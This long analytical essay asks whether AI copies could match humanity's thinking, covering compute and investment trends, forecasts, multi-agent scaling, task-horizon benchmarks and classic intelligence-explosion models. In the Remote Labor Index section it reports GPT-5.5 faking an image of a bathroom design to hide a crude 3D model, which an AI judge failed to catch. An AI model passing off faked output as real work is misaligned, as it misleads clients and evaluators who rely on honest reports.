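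A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, Epoch AI estimates. If sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year, builders have to start work today on sites for nearly seven times the computing power that chipmakers now sell in a quarter. Builders have managed rapid growth so far. OpenAI tripled its data centres' power capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

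Memory limits agents more than ordinary chatbots because agents keep long records. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI modelled Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, running on all of Nvidia's newest chips in use at the end of 2025. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, which is common in long programming sessions, they could generate only 500 million.

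Memory speed across the world's chips was growing 4.1-fold a year and computing power 3.4-fold, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. Epoch AI concluded that a shortage was near, especially for agents, and noted that Anthropic had already cut its users' quotas at peak hours. A shortage would raise the price of the largest models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. Those users would not necessarily have worse AI than before, because small models improve quickly.

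Local opponents also blocked or delayed $64 billion worth of American data-centre projects between May 2024 and March 2025, according to Data Center Watch, a research project that follows such disputes. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of building one gigawatt at $38 billion, so those projects amount to less than two gigawatts. Opposition would have to become much more widespread to change the dates above. If protests permanently removed a tenth of all new capacity, growth of 2.5-fold a year would make up the loss in six weeks. A rule that delayed every new site by a year would push the dates back by about a year.

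### Money, and the loop that could supply it

Capital may be a tighter limit than land. Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* reports that the five largest American technology companies spent about $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* cites the paper's projections of $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027, or about 19% of private fixed investment in the United States. Spending would double in 2026 but grow only 1.4-fold in 2027. If chips kept their share of the budget and improved at the usual rate, the computing power bought each year would grow about 2.1-fold in 2027, somewhat below the recent trend.

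Matching waking humanity would cost far more than that. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the 1,000 gigawatts in the most favourable frontier-model case would cost $38 trillion, or 35 years of spending at the 2027 level. The 90 gigawatts for DeepSeek's model would cost about $3.4 trillion, or a little over three years of that spending.

AI might earn this money itself. Suppose a company owns $100 billion worth of chips that earn $50 billion a year after running costs, and it spends all of that on new chips. If the new chips do 1.49 times as much work per dollar, the company's capacity grows by about 75% in a year. The added capacity can do more paid work, which pays for more chips. Growth continues at this rate only if customers buy the extra work and its price doesn't fall too much. If 75% more work lowers the price by 43%, the company earns the same $50 billion.

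In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) built this kind of loop into a model of the whole economy. They distinguish an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for further research, from a technological one, in which progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review article for general readers, they explain that chips and software need separate treatment because each has its own research effort and investment.

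In the model, growth speeds up without limit if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, even if neither is strong enough alone. In one simple simulation, AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and singular growth follows within six years. Davidson and colleagues find that this result holds even when there are tasks AI cannot yet do, if automation spreads to them fast enough. The six-year figure therefore depends on how fast automation spreads, which nobody has yet measured across the economy.

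One objection is that investment cannot outgrow the economy for long. Epoch AI put American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks at 1.4% of gross domestic product (GDP) in early 2026, up from 0.7%. If that spending grows 1.7-fold a year, the rate needed to sustain the chip trend, it will reach roughly a quarter of today's GDP by the autumn of 2031 and all of it by about 2034. The dates for parity in hours at 2.5-fold growth fall in the same years, so they depend on a level of investment that no country has tried in peacetime.

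In Davidson and colleagues' model, the economic loop also raises GDP. If the economy grew 1.7-fold a year, investment could keep growing at that rate indefinitely without taking a larger share of GDP. The evidence so far does not show such an effect. According to a Federal Reserve estimate cited by Epoch AI, AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to American growth in the first three quarters of 2025. But that contribution came from spending on building AI, while the loop depends on growth from the work AI does.

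The companies building AI are running short of their own money. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Wachter and Wachter warn that the largest companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in step with their spending. In *Russell's Teapot* (2026), the economist Servaas Storm points to cash shortages at important AI companies, a developing price war and strained private lenders. He argues that the boom would fail even without these problems because AI will do little for productivity.

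Storm's paper appeared in April 2026, and the leading developers' spending has not yet gone as it predicted. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. That conclusion covers the next year or two, so Storm could still be right about later years.

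The effect of any crash would depend heavily on its timing. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) presents a model in which temporary optimism can fund a build-out that cautious investors would never start. In this model, if share prices fall before the stock of capital passes a certain threshold, the economy returns to its old path. If they fall later, investors lose money, but the data centres remain, and whoever buys them can keep using them to run agents.

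### Forecasts of AI exceeding all human minds

People have been predicting when AI will overtake humanity for at least 25 years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the most explicit early calculation in his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and assumed that the long-run fall in the price of computing would continue. He projected that $1,000 would buy the capacity of one brain around 2023 and that of the entire human race around 2049.

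The first forecast missed by a wide margin. In 2023, ten H100s, which together reach 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, cost several hundred thousand dollars. The second forecast needs a ten-billion-fold improvement in 26 years, or about 2.4-fold a year. At the 49% a year that Epoch has measured since 2023, that improvement would take 58 years.

Kurzweil's forecast for total computing has held up much better. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) lowered his estimate for one brain to 10¹⁶ calculations per second. It projected that by the early 2030s the computing power added each year would roughly equal that of all living human brains, about 10²⁶ calculations per second. The world's AI chips could do about 6 × 10²² operations per second in mid-2026, and at recent growth rates they would reach 10²⁶ around 2034. Computing got cheaper more slowly than Kurzweil expected, but companies have bought enormous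 amounts of it. He placed the decisive point, the "Singularity", in 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created in a year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence.

Later forecasts include less arithmetic. In October 2023 Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, predicted that within ten years AI would be ten times as intelligent as all humans combined. In the spring of 2024 Elon Musk named 2029 as the date for AI to surpass all humans. That December he wrote that it might happen by 2027 or 2028, and by July 2026 his date was 2031.

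| Forecaster and date | What AI will match or exceed | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2001 | computing power of all human brains, for $1,000 | 2049 | price trend |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | computing power of all human brains, from one year's new computers | early 2030s | price trend and expected spending |
| Son, 2023 | ten times all human intelligence | by 2033 | judgement |
| Musk, April 2024 | "sentient compute" of all humans | 2029 | judgement |
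| Musk, December 2024 | intelligence of all humans | 2027 or 2028 | judgement |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025 | research labour of all humans | by 2045 | trends in compute, software and test scores |
| Thompson, February 2026 | words produced by all humans | June 2026 | tenfold growth a year |
| Musk, July 2026 | total intelligence of humanity | 2031 | judgement |

Only Thompson's date has passed. In May 2026 Epoch AI cited an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together processed 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 440 trillion a day. If models wrote one in four of those tokens, as Thompson assumes, they produced about 110 trillion a day, compared with 176 trillion for all people. At tenfold growth a year, models would have closed that gap in two and a half months, close to Thompson's date. If they wrote only one token for every eight they read, the ratio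 in Epoch's standard case, the gap would have taken six to seven months to close.

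## Whether many AI copies would equal humanity's output

The dates above treat an hour of AI thinking as equal to an hour of human thinking. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that many economic models of AI progress do much the same. In these models, doubling software efficiency gives twice as many workers of the same ability. Ord calls runaway growth of this kind a "labour explosion" and notes that it leaves out any gain in intelligence. Whether billions of such workers would match humanity's output depends on how much each extra copy adds.

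### The advantages of copies

A company that has trained one good model can run a thousand copies as soon as it has the chips, whereas a country that wants a thousand more surgeons has to train each of them for years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of AI, draws this contrast in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), comparing newborn humans, who all have to start from scratch, with software, whose knowledge can be copied.

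Copies also work without sleep. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up. The earlier worker counts were based on each copy doing one hour of human work per hour, so they may be too low for such tasks. The explainer *How can an AGI be smarter than all of humanity?* adds that copies could coordinate much better than people, because they communicate easily and their designers could build them to cooperate.

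Yudkowsky and the explainer also cite a 1999 chess game in which the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky argues that the crowd lost because human speech was too slow to let thousands of brains work as one. The game is good evidence that a slightly better mind can beat a crowd, at least one that chooses its moves by voting. But it supports the case for copies only if each copy thinks better than a person, because copies that think worse would be in the same position as the crowd that lost.

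### Copies that make the same mistakes

Copies of one model have had the same training, so they tend to go wrong in the same places. A standard formula in statistics gives the cost of this. Suppose N copies estimate the same quantity, each is equally reliable, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

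N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, ten copies are worth 3.6 independent ones and a hundred are worth 4.8. A billion are worth 5.

Experiments with teams of language models have found a similar pattern. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that teams of identical agents soon stopped improving as they grew, because their outputs were strongly correlated. Teams that mixed different models, instructions or tools kept improving, and two different agents could do as well as sixteen identical ones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to predict, from a small trial, how many members of a larger team will add independent evidence. As teams grow, that number approaches a fixed limit for some and keeps rising for others.

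Coordinating many copies can reduce their performance. Jialing Li (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had copies of one model take turns working on a problem and varied the number of copies. The best number depended on the type of task, the copies needed to be fairly capable to begin with, and the effort of coordination lowered some teams' performance. The largest of these comparisons, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), tested 260 set-ups on six benchmarks. Coordination helped less when a single agent was already good at the task, and errors spread more in teams where no central agent checked the work.

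These results are about groups working together on one problem. When a job splits into separate parts, the millionth copy can be as useful as the first. The papers also describe small teams, so they are weak evidence about organisations of a million agents, which might find better ways to divide their work. Developers can make agents more varied too, but the world uses only a few leading models, while each of its 8.3 billion people has had a different life.

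### Local knowledge, experience and instruments

Running more copies of an AI agent does not give them the context that a job requires. A capable new employee may be of little use in the first week because so much of the job depends on things nobody has written down, and agents usually start every task in that position. METR compares its two-hour tasks to work that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and notes that most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge (know-how that people find hard to put into words) and familiarity with the project.

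Agents can gain some experience if they have a memory. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) gave teams of agents a store of past experience and had them do a series of tasks. Performance rose over the series for every model and team size. Larger teams were usually better, but with the model Qwen3-32B, a team of three beat a team of five. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a team of five overtook a team of seven after about the fifth task. Larger teams always cost more, so a few agents with more experience can be better value.

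Some facts also can't be learned through any amount of thinking or reading. To find out whether a drug works, a million copies would still have to wait for a trial in which people or machines treat patients and measure the results. *Limits to Learning*, a forum essay that draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, argues more broadly that data fundamentally limits what we call intelligence, whether it runs on brains or chips. According to Henrich, humans surpassed other primates because they built up culture over generations, and a single human brain is much less impressive without it.

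### Chollet's argument that intelligence lies in civilisation

The AI researcher François Chollet made the best-known argument of this kind in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argues that a brain can do little alone. Children who grow up in the wild do not acquire language or other human behaviour, even after they return to society. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and a language of perhaps a few thousand words. People with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional power over the world. Chollet concludes that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in books, tools, institutions and other people. Because it took billions of people thousands of years to develop AI, he argues, a single AI, however clever, could no more design its own successor than a single person could.

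The blog post *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) disagrees with the conclusion but accepts that the people who changed history seldom did so by intelligence alone.

In a point-by-point reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky argues that evolution had no reason to produce brains that develop without other people, because children have always grown up among them. That human brains need other people to develop therefore tells us little about what an engineer could build. He also argues that the range of human ability is a poor guide to the range of possible minds, because Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other brains or ten thousand times faster. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that played the board game Go against itself for three days and surpassed all the knowledge of the game that people had accumulated over many centuries.

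Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games and learn from each result. Medicine and politics offer nothing like that, which makes Go a weaker example than it looks. Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between the two cases because humanity also taught itself everything it knows. But humanity did so slowly and by dealing with the physical world. Even Yudkowsky guesses that if researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no new physical experiments, progress in AI might speed up only fiftyfold.

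Chollet's argument was about a single AI that improves itself, so it has less force against the claim that many copies could together match humanity's output. Language models learn from a large part of what civilisation has written down, so they start with much of what a child growing up in the wild never gets. Millions of copies with shared notes and tools would also be more like a society than a single brain. Part of the argument still applies, because much of culture is unwritten and adding to culture takes time and contact with the world.

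### Results that a computer can check

The similarity of AI copies matters less when a computer can check their answers. Suppose each attempt at a proof has one chance in a thousand of succeeding. If the attempts are independent, 1,000 of them give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 5,000 give 99%. A proof checker can then find a successful attempt, which somebody would otherwise have to pick out from thousands of failures.

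Repeated attempts help only if each one has some chance of success. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even with a perfect checker, repeated attempts at the mixed third could raise GPT-5's overall success rate only from about a half to about two thirds. But METR makes only six attempts per task, so thousands of attempts might solve some of the tasks that GPT-5 always failed.

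Mathematics suits this method very well, and in autumn 2026 AI solved mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

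OpenAI followed by disproving two conjectures. The first, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a many-sided shape in high dimensions. Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (2026) reports that the disproof passed the Lean proof checker. The second was the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology, the study of shapes and spaces. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that an internal model proved the main result in Lean.

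Measured by new knowledge, AI has therefore already done things in mathematics that all the world's mathematicians had not managed, though people still had a part in them. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

A search in biology is a better test of what large numbers of copies can do. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. Together the agents searched for almost 20,000 hours, about as long as one person works in ten years at a full-time job. The job suits copies because agents can search different parts of a database at the same time, and for the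 same reason METR would count it as a short task done many times.

The value of the result is in dispute. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. Mestre called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them, according to *The New York Times* (2026) in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

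If Mestre is right that the findings match, the agents saved a great deal of time but added less new knowledge than first appeared. As of early October, no one had worked out what the enzymes do. Biologists will probably need to run laboratory experiments to find out, and 950 agents cannot do those by reading databases.

### Time horizons on clean and messy tasks

The most quoted measure of AI's progress on longer work is the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then tests a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty in human working time, not how long the AI takes.

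By early 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. Its January set had 228 tasks, of which 31 took people eight hours or more, and METR considered any result above 16 hours unreliable (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives METR's updated results, which include much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace it would reach a working year in about 20 months.

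Doubling the time a task takes a human does not always make it harder for an AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the time horizons of 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, which gives some support to extrapolating the recent trend.

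The larger problem is that METR's tasks are clean, with full descriptions and results that software can score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report, measured how well agents do the work that OpenAI's researchers give them. Without help, agents completed 46% of the research tasks that take two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Their 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks is thus probably around two or three hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's. Results also varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference.

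The gap widens at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success. Extrapolation from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (implying about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The exact ratios are unreliable because Naam estimated the benchmark figure from the models' scores on other tests, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. However, a tenfold error would still leave a large gap.

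### Work that needs judgement

Part of the gap comes from how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for programs and proofs, because a computer can score millions of attempts, but badly for decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because success is hard to define and may take years to appear.

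METR's November update included some tasks of this sort. Models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a similar shortfall in ordinary office work. It tested six models on real tasks from Epoch, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

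OpenAI organises its research around this difference. In September it announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (2026), says that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

The Remote Labor Index tests a wider range of work, using 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the AI passes if a client would find its work at least as good.

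*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) found that the best agent in October 2025 passed on 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, by the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each managed about 21%. Some of the earlier rise came from better working methods, such as the Center for AI Safety's addition of a second agent that criticises the first one's work until it accepts the work or the budget runs out.

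Time horizons do not work on this index, because models did no worse on projects that took people longer. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but they failed at quick jobs such as writing down the notes of a piece of music. A forecast based on task length would not predict those failures.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it tuned on older models and then applied to newer ones. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design whose 3D model was crude. To catch this, a judge has to open the design in professional software and inspect it, which is the kind of work that agents do badly. When AI judges share the weaknesses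 of AI workers, adding more copies of both does not reliably improve the result.

Matching humanity's combined thinking requires breadth, so the projects that AI still fails matter more than the ones it passes. The index covers only work that people can do remotely on a computer, but people also raise children, settle disputes, run hospitals and decide which questions are worth studying. Billions of excellent programmers and mathematicians would not make up for a shortage of thinking about those things, and a later section treats such shortages formally. But the number of projects AI passes rose from 6 to 99 in 13 months, so the list of failures can shrink quickly.

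### Whether anything forbids parity in principle

Chollet cites a theorem that might seem to rule out general intelligence of any kind. The "no free lunch" theorem states that, averaged over all possible problems, no method does better than random guessing. Yudkowsky replies that the average includes worlds without any patterns, and we don't live in one. His example is Laplace's rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives this probability that the next toss will be heads:

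(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives a chance of about two thirds that the next toss is heads. If every sequence of tosses were equally likely, past tosses would not help predict the next one, and the rule would be useless. Where biased coins exist, the rule can be used to learn the bias of any of them. A person's method is more general, because a person can also spot patterns that the rule cannot capture, such as strict alternation. The theorem applies to human brains as much as to computers, and people still do science, so it cannot show that AI must fall short of people.

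The data limit derived in *Limits to Learning* has the same weakness when used to argue that AI couldn't match humanity. If data limits every kind of mind, it limits humanity too, so AI with the same books, instruments and time could in principle get as far as humans do.

A stronger barrier would exist if brains did something no machine could reproduce, but nobody has shown that they do. Without such a barrier, a machine could match any one person, and enough machines with different experiences could match everyone. Physics sets limits on energy, matter and the speed of signals, but 8.3 billion human brains already operate within those limits.

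Present systems also judge open-ended work poorly, learn little from their own experience unless someone adds a memory, and rely on people for most physical experiments. Some remedies would make useful copies take longer to produce. For example, copies can become as varied as people if each spends years in a different job, but developers would have to wait for that experience, and the copies would keep their main advantage over people only if they could pass it on to one another.

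## The argument that intelligence could double ever faster

People have done most of the research behind AI's growth so far. An intelligence explosion could begin if AI did that research itself. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. People would have designed the first one, so it could design a machine better than itself. That machine could do the same, and so on. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

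This reasoning leaves out how large each step is and how long it takes. If each machine were 0.1% better than the one before and took ten years to build, Good's argument would still hold, but ability would take almost 7,000 years to double.

### Two years, one year, six months

Yudkowsky supplied the missing speeds in 1996, in a few lines that Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of researchers' work. Suppose also that the researchers are AIs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. After n doublings, the time elapsed in years is

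2 + 1 + 1/2 + ... + 2/2ⁿ⁻¹ = 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ)

Ten doublings make the computers 1,024 times as fast and take 34 hours less than four years. The total never reaches four years, however many doublings follow, so this is singular growth.

The researchers would not notice any acceleration, because each doubling would still take two years of their lives, but an outside observer would see each doubling take half as long as the one before. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a whole society that runs on the chips it makes, whose citizens notice each doubling only because the planets seem to move more slowly. At 1,024 times human speed, the researchers would live through almost three years between one noon and the next. If an outsider took an hour to answer their question, they would wait about six weeks.

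Chalmers and Ord both trace this argument to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, but Solomonoff's own model was about the number of researchers more than their speed. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a research community that keeps buying artificial members as computing gets cheaper. Two equations describe it:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the whole community, people and machines together, and x is the amount of computing that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending. Solomonoff set A so that x would double every four years if the community stayed at its starting size. Once the artificial researchers match the human ones, the doubling time falls to two years. A larger community makes computing cheaper sooner, which in turn lets the community grow faster.

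In this model, spending less money (a lower R) delays the date when the community becomes infinite but does not prevent it. If a year's spending at the starting price could buy a second community as large as the first (R = 1), the community becomes infinite in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half.

Solomonoff expected hardware equal to one brain to cost about $10,000 in 2025. That was a good forecast if Carlsmith's central estimate is right, because an H100, which costs tens of thousands of dollars, would match two brains. Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and he predicted only that growth would be at least 100-fold over the 11 years.

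### What the sequence takes for granted

The four-year figure depends on five assumptions: AI does all the research, thinking speed is the only scarce input, every doubling takes the same amount of work, no step has a minimum duration, and intelligence is not near a limit. The table changes one assumption at a time, using invented numbers.

| Change to the classic sequence | Time for ten doublings | What happens to later doublings |
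|---|---|---|
| None | just under 4 years | each takes half as long as the last |
| People still do a tenth of the work, at human speed | 5.6 years | they approach ten weeks each |
| Each doubling also needs three months of experiments | 6.5 years | they approach three months each |
| Each doubling needs twice as much work as the last | 20 years | they stay at two years each |
| No doubling can take less than a month | 4.3 years | they stay at one month each |
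| Speed cannot rise more than 64-fold | never | they stop after six |

Limits from people, experiments and minimum durations turn singular growth into ordinary exponential growth, but they hardly delay the first thousandfold gain. How fast the work per doubling grows matters much more. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, because ideas get harder to find, ten doublings take seven and a half years and growth is still singular. If each needs three times as much, ten doublings take 227 years.

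A temporary stall in chip progress would also cause little delay once the researchers think much faster than humans. Yudkowsky imagines chips that stop improving until researchers have done ten more years of work at human speed. At 64 times that speed, the work would take about eight weeks.

In a mailing-list message two years after publishing the sequence, Yudkowsky (1998) called it an illustration of positive feedback and said it was not plausible as a scenario. He saw no justification for assuming that the doublings would continue forever, or that AIs would have the same abilities and doubling time as human researchers. He also thought the sequence was too cautious in one respect, because it left out gains in intelligence.

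The first objections came from the same circle. Within the year, the economist Robin Hanson replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that somebody would have to show why it should double every two years of researchers' time (Hanson, 1996). William Kitchen (1996) answered the first point by arguing that more speed is enough if the machines start out as intelligent as people. But he agreed with the second, because chip designers already relied on computers for simulation and layout, and there were many more designers than before. Since the historical doubling time came from a growing workforce with improving tools, a fixed group of AIs that only got faster might need much more than two years of work for each doubling. Kitchen expected AI to shorten the doubling time but leave it constant.

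Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the question in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008. By then Yudkowsky distinguished sharply between engineers who use computers and engineers who run on them. He imagined giving engineers at the chipmaker Intel computers from ten years in the future, without the knowledge of how to build them, and guessed that the doubling time would fall from 18 months to perhaps 17. If the engineers were instead programs running on chips six doublings ahead, they would work 64 times as fast.

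A commenter objected that nobody could design modern chips without modern computers to simulate them. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could cluster many old machines at a modest cost, though neither he nor the commenter had figures from Intel. He admitted that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder.

Hanson objected more broadly that many loops in an economy contain factors that encourage one another without making growth accelerate, and that Yudkowsky's equation left out things that even the simplest growth models include. Yudkowsky conceded that most such loops do not make growth accelerate. He gave the example of a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form that a computer can run. A compiler that improves the programs it translates can make itself faster by translating itself, but only once, because a second attempt produces the same result. For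 growth to accelerate, each improvement has to make further improvements easier.

### How strong the feedback has to be

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) looked for the weakest feedback that would still produce a singularity. He began with discoveries whose effects multiply. One discovery might halve a program's work, another might double the computation from the same number of circuits, and a third might double the number of circuits that fit on a chip. Together they would make computing eight times as powerful. If W is the world's knowledge and V is the speed of computers, then V = exp(W), so speed grows exponentially as knowledge accumulates.

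When people do all the research at a steady pace, W rises steadily and V grows exponentially, as chips did for decades. When computers do the research, knowledge grows at a rate equal to their speed:

dW/dt = V = exp(W)

The solution is V = −1/t, where t is negative and counts up to zero. The speed V rises from 0.1 at t = −10 to 1 at t = −1 and 10 at t = −0.1, and becomes infinite at t = 0.

Moravec called the assumption behind this "surely too optimistic", because new discoveries often replace old ones instead of multiplying their effect. He then tried weaker links between knowledge and speed. Growth is only exponential if speed rises in proportion to knowledge (V = W), but the model again produces a singularity if speed rises with the square of knowledge (V = W²). The square is a reasonable assumption, since it would follow if each computer's power and the number of computers both grew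 in proportion to knowledge.

Four years later, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that the boundary between growth that reaches a singularity and growth that doesn't lies extremely close to exponential growth. If x grows at a rate equal to x raised to some power, any power above 1 produces a singularity, even 1.01. But some laws, such as dx/dt = x(1 + log x), outpace every exponential without ever reaching a singularity. In the table, x starts at 1 with the same initial growth rate under each law, and time is in years.

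| Growth rate of x | Years to 1,000-fold | Years to 1,000,000-fold | Year of singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6.9 | 13.8 | none |
| x to the power 1.01 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 100 |
| x to the power 1.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10 |
| x(1 + log x) | 2.1 | 2.7 | none |
| x² | just under 1 | just under 1 | 1 |

The law with power 1.01 has a singularity, but over the first millionfold gain it is hardly faster than an ordinary exponential. The logarithmic law reaches a millionfold gain in about a fifth of the time, even though it has no singularity. If physical limits stop growth at that point, it matters little which laws would have become infinite later.

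Ord notes that Kurzweil, the person most associated with the singularity, preferred a law of the logarithmic kind because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Ord thinks such a law could arise if the researchers were AIs and each became slightly more productive as their population grew, for example by learning from the others' work.

### Getting smarter as well as faster

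All of these equations describe computing speed or the number of researchers. Yudkowsky considered speed the less interesting part of the problem. A chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's brain volume, but it could not do a person's year of work in four years, or in any number of years. Chalmers distinguishes a speed explosion, in which the same minds run faster and faster, from an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of minds is more intelligent than the last, and either could happen without the other.

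Chalmers also rebuilt Good's argument so that critics could see which step they had to deny. He assumes that AI will eventually exceed the most intelligent human, and that each system will then create a successor more intelligent by at least a fixed ratio. After enough generations, a system would be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

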